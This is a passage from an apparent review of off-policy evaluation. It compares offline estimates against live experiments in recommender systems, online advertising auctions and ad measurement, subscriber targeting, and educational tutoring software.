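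New items pose the opposite problem, because the log can't contain anyone's response to them. This is common in large recommenders, where a candidate generator reduces a huge catalogue to a short list and a second policy chooses from it. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when the candidate generator changes, in *Off-Policy Evaluation of Candidate Generators in Two-Stage Recommender Systems*. Standard importance sampling adds nothing to the estimate for the new items. If every product had a click rate of 5% and new products were to fill 30% of the recommendations, the estimate would be 3.5% instead of 5%.

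They propose two remedies. One treats the second policy as if it chose only among candidates that both generators offer, which works if the new items perform about as well as the shared ones. The other groups each new item with similar old items and uses responses to the old items to estimate responses to the new one. Both can be combined with a model that predicts each item's reward.

The researchers tested these methods on synthetic data and on the public ZOZOTOWN data. In the ZOZOTOWN test, they deleted 40 of 80 products from a randomised log and estimated the click rate of a policy that chose among all 80. The root mean squared error was about 0.13 percentage points for the ordinary doubly robust method and 0.07 for the version that groups similar products. Bias made up over 90% of the remaining squared error, so a larger log would have helped little. The researchers could check the estimates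 because the "new" products had been on sale all along, but for the same reason the experiment doesn't show how well the methods would work for products that are new to customers. The paper doesn't report a live test of a new candidate generator.

### Accuracy on held-out data

Most published research on recommenders doesn't estimate a policy's value. Jeunen explains that researchers usually hide some of the items that users clicked or bought, train a model on the rest and score it by how well it predicts the hidden ones. A model therefore scores well by guessing what people chose while another system decided what they saw. A good recommendation that the other system never made may count as a mistake, because the data don't distinguish items a user disliked from items they never saw. If researchers hide items at random, the model may also learn from later choices to predict earlier ones,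 which is impossible in live use.

A study of the video service Showmax shows how badly an offline estimate can mislead when it ignores how the old system chose its recommendations. *Comparing Offline and Online Evaluation Results of Recommender Systems* (Rehorek, Biza and colleagues, 2018) tested three models for suggesting what to watch next, each of which made about 9,500 live recommendations. It also applied the replay method from the Yahoo study to the top suggestions in Showmax's ordinary logs. Those suggestions came from the production recommender rather than being chosen at random, as the logged stories at Yahoo were.

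| Model recommends | Live click rate | Offline estimate |
|---|---|---|
| What similar viewers watched | 6.21% | 1.26% |
| Titles with similar descriptions | 5.46% | 5.16% |
| Titles with similar audiences | 3.84% | 3.69% |

The offline estimates for two models were close to their live results, but the model that won the live test ranked last offline, and its estimate was off by a factor of about 5. Rehorek and colleagues attribute this to the production system, which was nearly identical to the winning model. The other models used very different methods from the production system, and the titles that both recommended tend to be safe choices with high click rates.

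This explanation is incomplete. It would account for overestimates for the other two models, but their estimates were slightly too low. It also doesn't explain why a near copy of the production system, which had a live click rate of 6.06%, scored 1.26% on the suggestions they shared. The offline log may have counted clicks or recommendations differently, but the paper doesn't examine this.

The researchers propose another score, which divides the clicked matches by all suggestions that either matched or got a click. It put the live winner first, at 0.029, but gave the other two models 0.022 each, although their live click rates were very different. The researchers acknowledge that the score can penalise a good model for recommending different titles from the current one. Because the study covered only three models and the winner was almost the same as the production system, the results can't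 show whether the score would rate a real innovation highly.

### When the score measures the wrong outcome

An accuracy score can also fail because it is a proxy for what the business wants, and it helps only if changes that improve it also improve the real outcome. In *150 successful machine learning models*, Bernardi and colleagues (2019) found that a model's performance at the travel site Booking.com is not the same as its business performance. Their basis for comparison was unusually broad, as dozens of teams had built the applications and validated them in randomised trials, according to MLOps Community's *Learning from 150 Successful ML-enabled Products at Booking.com*.

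Pinterest had a similar experience with models that predict whether an advertisement will lead to a purchase or another action the advertiser wants. According to daily.dev's *Bridging the Gap*, new models had 20% to 45% less prediction error offline, but their A/B tests showed either no gain or a loss. This was partly because some influential inputs were available in the training logs but not in the live system, and because the numerical descriptions of requests and of items sometimes came from different versions of a model. sysdesign-wiki's *Bridging the Gap* (2026) adds that even correct predictions can fail to lower the advertiser's cost per action, for example when later stages of the system show the same advertisements anyway.

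Amazon's product search is the main counterexample. *How Well do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance of Product Ranking Models?* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) compared offline accuracy metrics with live results for 114 pairs of ranking algorithms. The live tests used interleaving, which merges the results of two algorithms on one page and credits each purchase to the algorithm that supplied the product. To compute the offline metrics, the team replayed about two million recent searches and checked how high each algorithm ranked the products that people had bought. On the best metrics, the higher-scoring algorithm also won the live test in 94% of all pairs, and in 98 of the 101 pairs (97%) with a statistically significant live difference.

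Agreement on the 101 clear pairs fell to between 66% and 78% when the team replaced actual purchases with each product's estimated probability of purchase, adjusted for its position on the page. The adjustment should in principle have removed a bias, but it also made the score a less direct measure of what the live test counted. The paper doesn't report how often the newer algorithm won, so it's unclear how much better the 97% is than always predicting that the newer one would win. The 97% also measures only how often the estimates picked the better algorithm, not how well they predicted the size of the difference in sales.

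A small change in the formula can reverse a ranking of recommenders. A common score, discounted cumulative gain, gives credit for each relevant item and more credit for higher positions. Researchers often normalise it by dividing each user's score by the best possible score for that user. Suppose the best possible scores are 4 for one user and 1 for another. Recommender A scores 3.2 and 0.2, and recommender B scores 2.4 and 0.6. A has the higher total, 3.4 against 3.0, but B has the higher normalised average, 0.6 against 0.5. Jeunen, Potapov and Ustimenko (2023), in *On (Normalised) Discounted Cumulative Gain as an Off-Policy Evaluation Metric*, prove that normalising can invert the order even when the original score is unbiased. In experiments at the social media company ShareChat, their unbiased version correlated strongly with live reward. The normalised score did well at Amazon, so normalising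 can invert the order but does not usually do so.

Companies can also measure which proxies work. In *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, Wilm and Normann (2025) used a single model at the German retailer OTTO to serve several test groups, each with a different balance of offline scores. The live experiment showed which scores correlated with clicks, purchases after a click and units sold. The Criteo and Spotify comparisons avoided the proxy problem by using the same kind of outcome offline and live, so they don't show whether a correct forecast of clicks or plays also predicts revenue or how long customers stay.

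### Airbnb's alternative

Airbnb's search team still uses offline evaluation for early checks, which take an hour or two, but considers it too inaccurate to choose candidates for A/B tests. *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that offline accuracy scores are often inconsistent with booking rates and that the probability of showing a given listing is hard to calculate in such a complex system. The team added a short live test between the offline check and the A/B test.

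One version, interleaving, agreed with the later A/B test on the direction of the change in 82% of 29 cases, and the two results had a correlation of 0.60. The other version, called "counterfactual evaluation", is a live experiment, not a forecast from old data. It shows each user results from only one algorithm, computes what the competing algorithm would have shown, and credits whichever ranked the booked listing clearly higher. Its main measure had a correlation of 0.65 with A/B results across 30 cases.

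These figures help in interpreting Criteo's correlation of 0.49, because even Airbnb's quick tests, which observed real users responding to the new algorithm, agreed only moderately with the A/B tests. Chance variation in the A/B results lowers any such correlation, so even a perfect forecast would score below 1. The comparison between companies is rough, because equally accurate forecasts produce a higher correlation when uplift varies more from test to test.

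Some of the disagreement at Airbnb was systematic. One new algorithm traded some of each listing's chance of being booked for another goal. Its A/B test showed no change in bookings, but interleaving showed a significant loss because users who saw both sets of listings side by side preferred those from the old algorithm. The other quick test could be unfair when one algorithm made better use of a user's recent activity, because that algorithm then benefited from searches and clicks prompted by its competitor's results.

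## How close did advertising estimates come to experiments?

The accuracy of advertising estimates has depended mainly on what they try to predict. Microsoft's forecasts of how new auction settings would perform on Bing missed the measured changes by about 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points on average. At Facebook, when researchers estimated the extra sales an advertisement caused without using a randomised control group, they were typically wrong by several times the true effect. Less evidence exists on rules that decide which customers get an offer. At *The Boston Globe*, a rule based on predicted long-term revenue did about as well as one based on the revenue later observed.

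### Changing the rules of an auction

When someone searches on Bing, advertisers compete for places on the results page. Bottou and colleagues describe a version of the system that multiplies each bid by the estimated chance of a click and ranks the ads by the result. Advertisers pay only for clicks, and the price is the lowest bid that would have kept the ad in its place.

In the experiment with random reserves, Bottou and colleagues made their estimates more precise by using the fact that users see the page but not the reserve. If any multiplier between 0.9 and 1.4 would have put the same ads in the same places, the system's choice among them makes no difference to the user. They therefore compared how likely the old and new settings were to produce that page, instead of that exact multiplier. This made the weights less extreme and widened the range of reserves they could evaluate. For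 revenue, they also had to account for the prices of clicked ads, because the reserve can change a price without changing the page. They show the close match with the live test only on a graph and don't give the size of the errors.

Microsoft later built a simulator for the same business, which Bayir, Xu and colleagues describe in *Genie* (2018). Genie runs logged searches, ads and bids through the live auction code with new settings, then uses a model trained on past clicks to predict how users would respond to the resulting pages. The replay reproduced more than 99% of logged requests, so the most likely sources of error are the click model and changes over time. Genie doesn't need random variation in the live system, and it can rerun old searches after another team has changed the code. Importance sampling may need a new log after such a change, because the old one came from a system that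 no longer exists.

The team compared the two methods over five periods in April and May 2018. In each period it randomised some settings, used importance sampling to choose better ones and tried those in an A/B test. It then used Genie to predict the effect of the same settings. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between the predicted and measured changes.

| | Importance sampling, earlier logs | Genie, earlier logs | Importance sampling, logs from the test period | Genie, logs from the test period |
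|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.27 | 1.16 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Ads above the results | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Clicks | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Cost per click | 1.14 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.66 |

This comparison tested forecasts for a later period, unlike the Yahoo and Adyen comparisons. Using earlier logs raised Genie's revenue error by about a third. Genie predicted prices and the number of ads, which depend heavily on the auction's rules, better than importance sampling did, and it predicted clicks about equally well. With only five periods, the smaller differences could be due to chance. The paper doesn't report the measured changes in these tests. If the new settings typically moved revenue by less than 1%, a forecast of no change would have beaten both methods.

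Predicted and live figures are both available for one larger change, a joint adjustment of several new models. In a three-day A/B test, the number of ads above the results rose by 4.74% and clicks rose by 0.14%. Genie's estimates from the previous week's logs were 5.33% and 0.04%. The estimate for ads was far better than assuming no change, while the estimate for clicks was an increase less than a third as large as the measured one. The number of ads is easier to predict because the auction code determines it, whereas clicks depend on what people do. Microsoft ran more than 10,000 Genie jobs a year, so one published example is weak evidence of how accurate the forecasts usually were.

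Bottou and colleagues had already warned about a weakness of simulators that rely on a click model. Suppose engineers want to decide how much weight the auction should give to its own uncertain estimates of click probability. A simulator that uses similar estimates in place of real users may have the same errors, and so lead the engineers to give the auction's estimates too much weight. Reweighting a randomised log avoids this because it uses real clicks.

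### When advertisers respond

Both methods hold the logged bids fixed, but advertisers watch their costs and change their bids. Suppose an advertiser buys 100 clicks a day at 60 cents each, and a higher reserve raises the price to 80 cents. A replay of the old bids predicts daily revenue of $80 instead of $60. But if the advertiser is willing to spend only $60 and lowers its bids until it gets 75 clicks, revenue doesn't rise.

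An ordinary A/B test can miss this too. If the new reserve applied to 10% of searches, the advertiser's average price would rise only to 62 cents, and it might not notice. If it did lower its bids, it would lower them for both groups of users, so much of the effect would disappear from the comparison between them. Statisticians call it interference when the treatment of one group affects the outcome in another. Bottou and colleagues think it is probably impossible to randomise users and advertisers at the same time.

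Their own live test assigned each page view separately, regardless of who the user was, to exclude such reactions and match the assumption that neither users nor advertisers would respond to the change. The close match is therefore good evidence that the reweighting worked, but it can't show how revenue would change in the months after a full launch. The same limit applies to Genie's A/B tests on a slice of Bing's traffic.

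Bottou and colleagues propose a way to estimate how advertisers would respond to small changes. It assumes that each advertiser has settled on the bid that maximises the value of its clicks minus their cost. At that bid, the value gained from bidding slightly more equals the extra cost:

v · ∂Y/∂b = ∂Z/∂b

Here v is the value of a click to the advertiser, Y the expected number of clicks, Z the expected payment and b the bid. If bidding one cent more would bring ten more clicks and cost $15 more, a click must be worth $1.50. Once analysts know these values, they can use the same condition to calculate how a small change in the rules would shift bids, and add the effect of those shifts to the forecast.

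Bing can't randomise bids, because advertisers expect to pay according to the bids they entered. But it can get the same ranking of ads by randomising its estimates of click probability instead. The method doesn't cover advertisers whose ads rarely appear, or those who might start bidding after the change. Bottou and colleagues don't report a live test of its forecasts.

### What did the ads add?

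Advertisers also want to know how many purchases their ads caused. This is hard to estimate without an experiment because the people who see or click on ads differ from those who don't. Bottou and colleagues give an example from Bing, using two samples of 2,000 pages with at least two ads above the search results. The table shows how often users clicked on the second ad.

| Predicted click rate of the second ad | Top ad has a low predicted click rate | Top ad has a high predicted click rate |
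|---|---|---|
| Low | 5.1% | 4.8% |
| High | 18.1% | 15.6% |
| All pages | 6.2% | 7.5% |

Overall, a strong top ad seems to help the ad below it, but within each row it seems to hurt it. The results probably differ because people looking for something to buy click more on every ad, and their searches also bring up ads with high predicted click rates. Splitting the pages by the second ad's predicted click rate removes some of this influence, but another unrecorded factor could reverse the result again.

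Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, tested whether much richer data could solve the problem. They used 663 experiments that advertisers started on Facebook between November 2019 and March 2020. Each experiment randomly divided the target audience into a test group, which could see the ad, and a control group, which could not. When the ad won an auction for someone in the control group, Facebook showed the runner-up instead, as it would have without the campaign. The median experiment lasted 30 days and included 7.4 million users. Most measured several outcomes, such as page views and purchases, giving 1,673 results.

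The researchers then tried to reproduce these results using only the test groups. In the median experiment, 77% of the test group had seen the ad, so they could compare those users with the 23% who had not. To adjust for differences between the two groups, they had more than 5,000 features of each user, including age, interests, recent activity, past dealings with the advertiser and Facebook's own prediction of how the user would respond.

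The study tested two methods, both based on deep learning. Propensity score matching estimates each user's chance of seeing the ad, sorts users into 100 bands by that chance, and within each band compares those who saw the ad with those who didn't. Double machine learning adds a model of the outcome and combines the two models in a formula closely related to the doubly robust method.

The results are in terms of lift, the percentage increase in the outcome that the ad caused among people who saw it. If 1.05% of them bought something and 1.00% would have done so without the ad, the lift is 5%.

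| | Early steps, such as page views | Middle steps, such as adding to a basket | Final steps, such as purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median lift in the experiments | 29% | 18% | 5% |
| Median estimate, double machine learning | 83% | 58% | 24% |
| Median estimate, matching | 173% | 176% | 64% |
| Median error, double machine learning (percentage points) | 115 | 103 | 57 |
| Median error, matching (percentage points) | 128 | 152 | 56 |

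Assuming that the ads had no effect would have been far more accurate than using either method. For campaigns with a positive lift, that assumption gives an error of 100% of the true lift, whereas the two methods had median errors between 488% and 948%. Most estimates were too high, but some were far too low. For middle steps with a true lift of around 56%, a quarter of the double machine learning estimates were about −100% or lower. A lift of −100% would mean that the ads had prevented every conversion.

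The adjustments removed some of the bias. In roughly four-fifths of cases, each method came closer to the experimental result than a simple comparison of people who had and hadn't seen the ad. Both methods also did better for campaigns aimed at new customers than for those aimed at people who had already dealt with the advertiser, but the average error remained high even in the more favourable settings.

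### Why thousands of features were not enough

Facebook runs an auction each time it can show someone an ad. The outcome depends on the competing bids at that moment and on predictions about the user that Facebook keeps updating. Most of the study's features described users on the Sunday before the campaign began, so they couldn't reflect changes during the following month. People who spent more time on Facebook during the campaign were more likely to see the ad. They also tended to be more active elsewhere online, where they might buy the product even without the ad.

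The remaining differences between users distorted the estimates more when ad effects were small. In the example with a 5% lift, suppose the comparison users would buy 0.85% of the time instead of 1.00%, a gap of 0.15 percentage points. The estimated lift would be 1.05/0.85 − 1, or about 24%, almost five times the true lift.

Gordon and colleagues therefore blame the data more than the models. To reconstruct who saw an ad and why, analysts would need to know whether the ad entered each auction, won it and then appeared on the user's screen. Facebook probably runs billions of auctions a day, each with hundreds of relevant data points, and platforms don't usually keep all of that data.

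The study followed a 2019 paper by Gordon and others, which tested observational methods on 15 Facebook experiments, using fewer user features than the later study. The 2019 paper's preferred method was the same matching method that later performed so poorly on the larger set of experiments. For search advertising, Gordon and colleagues cite a 2015 study of eBay by Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, which showed that companies that measure ads without experiments can spend far too much or too little on them. Estimates for search ads are especially prone to confounding because many people who click on the ads were already looking for the product.

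These failures do not carry over to logs like Bing's, where random choices with known probabilities rule out confounding. But the decision being evaluated must itself be randomized. Facebook randomly assigned people to the test group, yet comparisons within that group were still biased because the assignment did not determine which members saw the ad.

The failures are a reason to doubt estimates from ordinary production logs, where analysts have to estimate the propensities afterwards. The doubly robust method helps little there, because confounding can make both of its models wrong. Randomised logs can also give poor estimates for other reasons, such as the extreme weights in Criteo's product recommendations.

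### Predicting experiments from other experiments

Confounded measures can still be useful if past experiments show how far to trust them. Last-click attribution, a common measure, credits an ad with a purchase if the buyer clicked the ad within, for example, the previous seven days. It counts some purchases that would have happened anyway and misses purchases by people who saw the ad but didn't click. Across 2,226 results from Meta, it overstated the average number of extra conversions per dollar by a third, with overstatements of about 20% in e-commerce and 100% in travel.

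In *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023) trained a model on these experiments to predict the true effect of other campaigns. The model uses each campaign's settings and overall results, including its last-click count, but no control group. It learns from the experiments how much to discount that count for different campaigns, rather than assuming that the ad caused every attributed purchase.

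On campaigns outside its training data, PIE had an R² of 0.88, compared with 0.19 for the raw last-click count. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means doing no better than predicting the average effect for every campaign. PIE therefore clearly beat a simple benchmark, unlike the earlier methods that relied on user features.

However, most of this accuracy depends on knowing how the campaign turned out. When the model used only features fixed beforehand, such as the target audience and bidding strategy, R² was 0.35, which is more relevant to an advertiser deciding whether to run a campaign. The 0.88 may also be somewhat inflated, because many experiments contributed several results and a random split can put results from the same experiment in both the training and test data.

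Accuracy fell when new campaigns differed more from those in the training data. For advertisers absent from the training data, R² was 0.72. A model trained on 2019 campaigns had an R² of 0.60 on 2020 campaigns, compared with 0.81 for a model trained on the same number of 2020 campaigns. All the experiments started within four months of one another, so the relationship between the features and the true effect must have changed quickly, perhaps because the holiday shopping season had ended.

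Gordon and colleagues also checked how often the errors would change a decision. If an advertiser counts a campaign as a success when it produces more extra purchases per dollar than its industry's median, PIE would lead to a different verdict from the experiment in about 12% of cases, and last-click attribution in about 19%. Last-click attribution did fairly well here despite its low R² because it ranked campaigns in nearly the right order. Most of its mistakes were campaigns it wrongly classed as successes.

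### Choosing whom to target

To decide which customers should receive a discount, a company can randomise the offer in one experiment, learn a rule from the results and apply it to later customers. Unlike in the Facebook comparisons, each customer's probability of receiving the offer in the experiment is known, but later customers may respond differently.

Simester, Timoshenko and Zoumpoulis trained rules on one field experiment and tested them in a second. According to *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (Yang, Eckles and colleagues, 2020), they found that both the mix of customers and the responses of customers with given traits changed between the experiments. They also examined how well different machine learning methods performed under these changes.

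Simester and colleagues also showed how to compare two rules more efficiently, by using only the customers whom the rules would treat differently. If the rules agree on 90% of customers, including those customers adds noise without helping to determine which rule is better. If outcomes are equally variable whether or not the rules agree, leaving out the 90% gives the same precision with about a tenth as many customers.

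Yang and colleagues also had to deal with an outcome that takes years to appear. In August 2018, they randomly chose some of about 45,000 digital subscribers to *The Boston Globe* and offered them a price of $4.99 a week instead of $6.93 for eight weeks. The discount costs the newspaper $15.52 for each subscriber who would have stayed anyway. It therefore pays off only if it extends the average subscription by more than about two weeks at full price, and much of that gain may come after the discount ends. A rule based on revenue in the first two months would probably reject too many worthwhile offers.

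The researchers instead used a surrogate index, a prediction of long-term revenue from earlier data. They trained a model on older records, in which long-term revenue was known, to predict it from six months of payments and reading. They then applied the model to subscribers in the experiment and used the doubly robust method to learn who should get a discount.

The index gives the right policy values only if the recorded payments and reading capture all of the discount's effect on long-term revenue. The relationship between early signs and later revenue must also be the same in the experiment as in the older records. Yang and colleagues explain how this second condition could fail. If only very loyal subscribers normally read certain sections, but a discount leads less loyal ones to read them too, the model would overestimate how long the less loyal subscribers will stay.

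Choosing the best offer is easier than predicting revenue, because the index only has to rank the offers correctly for each type of subscriber. But even a small error matters if it changes the order, such as by predicting a $1 gain from a discount that would actually lose $5.

When the long-term outcomes of the first experiment became available, the researchers used them to learn another rule and compared it with the one based on surrogate index predictions. The difference in performance was not statistically significant, and the data ruled out a large loss from using the predictions. The rule based on the index also beat one based on short-term proxies. The comparison is good evidence for the surrogate index, but it used data from the first experiment, so it doesn't show that the rule would work equally well on later subscribers.

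A second experiment, in July 2019, used the learned policy on about 95,000 subscribers. Each was offered one of four discounts, a $20 gift card or a thank-you email. To keep some randomness in the choice, the researchers relearned the policy on many resampled copies of the data and gave each offer a probability equal to the share of copies in which it came out best. This made the choice more random where the evidence was uncertain, and the researchers recorded the probabilities they needed to evaluate and update the policy.

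One discount had the same price and length as in 2018, but subscribers now had to click a button to claim it, whereas the newspaper had applied the earlier one automatically. The same rule could therefore have a different effect even on identical subscribers. Yang and colleagues estimate that their approach raised revenue by $4 million to $5 million over three years compared with the newspaper's existing practice. Part of this estimate is a projection, because their paper dates from February 2022, less than three years after the second experiment began.

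## Did teaching policies that looked better offline help real students?

Teaching software makes a sequence of decisions, such as which topic comes next or whether to give a hint. Each decision affects what the student knows at the next one and whether they are still using the software. Estimates from randomised logs correctly predicted improvements in a fractions game and in online science courses, where a policy made only a few decisions or made each one separately. Forecasts based on simulated students have been less reliable. In a fractions tutor, several models predicted a gain that did not appear. Classroom tests of policies for longer lessons have involved too few students to support firm conclusions.

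### The order of lessons in a fractions game

Refraction is a puzzle game in which children split laser beams to send the right fraction of power to each spaceship. Many players quit early. *Offline Policy Evaluation Across Representations with Applications to Educational Games* (Mandel, Liu and colleagues, 2014) describes how the game's developers searched old data for an order of concepts that would keep children playing, and then tested the order they found.

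After two introductory levels, the game taught six of seven concepts, each over two to four levels. Some concepts had to come before others, which left 560 possible orders. For about six weeks on the educational website BrainPOP, the game picked each next concept at random from those allowed, and about 11,300 players reached the first choice. A player scored one point for each concept completed after the first, for a total of 0 to 5. The last concept counted only if the player also finished a final test level.

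Importance sampling is difficult here because few players happened to follow any particular order. With 560 orders, an average of only about 20 players were assigned to each, and many of those quit along the way. The researchers therefore used a version that weights each point only by the choices made before it:

V(per decision) = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₜ rᵢₜ · wᵢ₁ · wᵢ₂ · … · wᵢₜ

Here rᵢₜ is the point that player i earned after choice t, and wᵢₜ is the importance weight of that choice. If a player's first two concepts match the new policy but the third doesn't, that player's data still helps estimate how many people would complete the second concept.

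School holidays change who plays the game, so the team tested whether each policy worked for players from a period it wasn't trained on. They divided the log into five consecutive periods, trained each policy on four, estimated its value in the fifth, and subtracted the random policy's value in that period.

The team then ran four policies at the same time, with 500 players each: the random order, the order the game's designers had chosen, the adaptive policy with the best estimate, and a fixed order derived from that policy. The adaptive policy scored 32% higher than the random and designers' orders, a statistically significant difference of 0.38 concepts, which implies averages of about 1.6 and 1.2. The fixed order did not significantly beat the random one. Offline, the adaptive policy had also ranked first, and the designers' order had ranked below random. In the live test, the designers'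 order again averaged slightly lower than the random order, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

All four live averages fell within their 95% intervals, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. The intervals were wide because the estimates varied a lot between periods, and the paper shows them only on a graph. Scores were relative to the random policy, so that policy's forecast was automatically zero and only the other three were real forecasts. The interval for the adaptive policy was also for the average of five policies, one from each training run, but the team deployed the one with the highest estimate.

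The test is better evidence that the estimates could identify a good policy. It also covered new players after the log had ended, unlike the comparisons at Yahoo and Adyen. But six decisions are few for a teaching policy, and this policy only chose between two fixed orders for each player, based on how they had done in the introduction. The outcome was the number of concepts completed, and players could get through most levels by trial and error. Mandel and colleagues did not give an exam because players could leave whenever they liked, so the result doesn't show that children learned more about fractions.

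### Testing a policy on simulated students

Many tutoring systems make dozens of decisions per student, so almost no student in the logs received every decision a new policy would have made. Researchers usually test the policy on a simulated student instead, which is a statistical model of how people learn.

One common model, Bayesian knowledge tracing, treats each skill as either learned or not learned. Each exercise gives a student who lacks the skill some chance of learning it. Students who have the skill sometimes slip, and those who lack it sometimes guess correctly. Suppose a student has a 50% chance of knowing a skill, with a 10% chance of slipping and a 20% chance of a lucky guess. A correct answer raises the probability that the student knows the skill to

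0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 82%.

If the exercise also teaches the skill to 30% of the students who lacked it, the probability that a student has the skill becomes 0.82 + 0.18 × 0.3, or about 87%. A tutor might keep setting exercises until that probability reaches 95%.

Researchers estimate a policy's value by fitting these probabilities to old logs and using the model as a simulator. At each step, the policy chooses an exercise, and the simulator draws an answer and updates the simulated student's knowledge.

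An estimate of how well a teaching policy works is likely to be too high if it comes from the same model that was used to produce the policy. Optimisation favours policies that benefit from the model's mistakes, and testing on the same model can't reveal those mistakes. Basic knowledge tracing, for example, leaves out forgetting. The table compares two ways of teaching 20 foreign words in an invented example.

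| Policy | Words known at the end, model without forgetting | Words known at the end, model with forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Drill each word until it is learned, then drop it | 20 | 9 |
| Return to every word at intervals | 16 | 14 |

Someone who relied only on the model without forgetting would choose the drill and expect a perfect score. Real experiments suggest that including forgetting in the model matters. In two vocabulary studies, policies derived from a model without forgetting did no better than simple alternatives. In 1972 the psychologist Richard Atkinson used a model with forgetting to choose which German words students practised, and his policy did 108% better than a random order.

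The model that fits the data best may not produce the best policy. Mandel and colleagues compared player models with 5, 10, 15 and 20 hidden states, the categories into which a model sorts players. The larger models were better at predicting the behaviour of players outside their training data, so they had not simply memorised the log. But the estimated value of the resulting policies peaked sharply at 10 states. A model can improve its fit by predicting details that make no difference to the decision. Mandel and colleagues give the example of a tea-making robot whose model predicts the exact temperature of cool water, when the robot only has to detect whether the water is boiling. Their comparison relies on offline estimates, though, because they didn't run the policies from the larger models on real players.

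Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill (2017), in *Robust Evaluation Matrix*, propose testing each candidate policy on several student models, including models not used to create it. The results form a table like the one above, with a row for each policy and a column for each model. A policy that beats the alternatives in every column is less likely to owe its score to one model's mistakes. Neither policy in the vocabulary example wins every column, because the better choice depends on whether students forget.

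Two earlier experiments illustrate the method. In a fractions tutor, a single model had overestimated how well an adaptive policy would work, and the live experiment, with more than 300 pupils, found no significant difference between five policies. In artificial concept-learning tasks, learned policies had generally beaten random teaching. Using the matrix could have given researchers reason to doubt the adaptive policy in the first experiment and support for the learned policies in the second. But the researchers already knew the live results, so neither case tested whether the matrix could predict them.

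A later experiment in the same fractions tutor tested a policy that the researchers had chosen using the matrix. The policy gave the quickest problems first and skipped skills that a pupil had probably mastered. The student models predicted that it would raise scores on a 16-point test by 0.31 to 2.23 points, and most predicted a gain of at least one point. The experiment included 220 pupils aged about 9 to 11, who averaged 7.97 points under the new policy and 8.12 under the old one. Scores improved slightly more from the pretest under the new policy, by 1.55 points against 1.32, but this difference was not significant. With about 110 pupils in each group, the experiment could have missed a small real gain. Even so, a forecast of no difference in final scores would have been more accurate than any of the models' predictions.

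The main flaw seems to have been that all the models assumed each problem would take as long as it had in old logs. In those logs, pupils had often met the quick problems after a lot of practice. When the new policy put these problems first, pupils took much longer over them. Running more models could not reveal this error, just as agreement between estimators did not reveal the hidden confounding in the simulated debt-collection business. The pupils also differed from those in the earlier data. When the researchers later fitted their models to a single school district, the predicted advantage was much smaller.

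### Hints for a million students

Another approach, which requires no model of the student, is to evaluate one small decision at a time with a very large randomised log. Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students*, did this for six online science courses from the CK-12 Foundation, a non-profit publisher of free teaching materials. When a student answers a question wrongly, the system shows one piece of help and lets the student try again. The help might be a hint, a paragraph from the lesson, definitions or the first letter of the answer.

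For several months the system chose at random from the help available for each question, and it logged more than 23.8 million cases from about a million students. The team then found which piece of help did best for each question and built a policy that always showed it. They estimated the policy's value by repeatedly training it on 80% of practice sessions and evaluating it on the rest.

The amount of data mattered. Schmucker and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by another group that covered 2,923 questions but averaged only 6.5 observations for each piece of help. The learned policy was only slightly better than random. In the CK-12 courses, Schmucker's team used only questions with at least 100 observations for each piece of help.

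In 2023 the team compared the learned policy with random help in about 166,000 new practice sessions. Session success, meaning that a student reached ten correct answers, rose in all six courses, by between 1.1 and 4.3 percentage points. The smallest gain, in physics, is within the margin of error. For biology, the paper gives both offline estimates and live results:

| Biology course | Offline: random help | Offline: learned policy | Live: random help | Live: learned policy |
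|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on second attempt | 55.1% | 66.4% | 58.5% | 68.3% |
| Session success | 82.0% | 82.7% | 67.6% | 71.2% |
| Estimated student ability | 0.058 | 0.104 | 0.866 | 1.013 |

The estimates had the right direction on all three measures. The predicted gain on second attempts, 11.3 percentage points, was also close to the live gain of 9.8. But the offline and live levels are not directly comparable. The random policy chose help in the same way both times, yet its session success rate was 82.0% offline and 67.6% live. The offline figures are averages over requests for help, so a session with many wrong answers counts many times, whereas the live figures are averages over sessions. The offline analysis also left out sessions with fewer than five answered questions.

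The gain in session success was five times as large in the live test as in the offline estimate, probably because the two figures measure different changes. The offline figure estimates the effect of improving one piece of help while the rest of the session stays random. In the live test, the learned policy chose the help throughout the session. The biology log contains about 3.8 pieces of help per session, so if their effects added up, the offline gain of 0.7 points would become about 2.7 points, much closer to the 3.6 that the team measured. The same rough calculation gives a predicted gain in ability of 0.17, compared with 0.15 in the live test.

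Random help is also a weak baseline. For biology questions with a relevant paragraph, a policy that always showed the paragraph had an estimated success rate of 61.5% on second attempts, compared with 67.3% for the learned policy. A simple rule might therefore have produced much of the improvement, but the team did not test it live.

Like the Refraction score, these outcomes don't directly measure lasting knowledge. Help that nearly gives away the answer can raise success on the second attempt without teaching much. On one biology question, 77% of students succeeded after reading a detailed paragraph and 69% after a short hint about a prefix. Students who saw the hint seemed to do better over the whole session, though the difference was within the margin of error. The researchers wanted the policy to improve both outcomes, but differences in ability were so hard to detect that for many questions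 they had to choose help based on its effect on the second attempt.

They also estimated offline whether matching help to each student would do better than giving everyone the same help. They found a significant benefit from personalisation for at most four of the 7,458 pieces of help. The live test included no personalised policy, so this remains an estimate. It applies only to single pieces of help on questions that mostly test recall, and personalising the teaching style of a whole lesson might matter more.

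### Choosing a policy for each group of students

Gao, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Selection for Initiating Human-Centric Experimental Design*, used data from 1,288 students across six semesters of a university probability course. In each lesson, a tutoring program presented 12 problems. For each problem, the program could show a worked solution, let the student solve it, or share the work with the student. During the first five semesters, it chose among these options at random, a policy that experts considered sound.

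The outcome was closer to learning than in the previous two studies, because students took an exam before and after using the program. The researchers measured improvement by the normalised learning gain, which gives more credit for the same improvement to students who started with higher scores:

gain = (score after − score before) / √(1 − score before)

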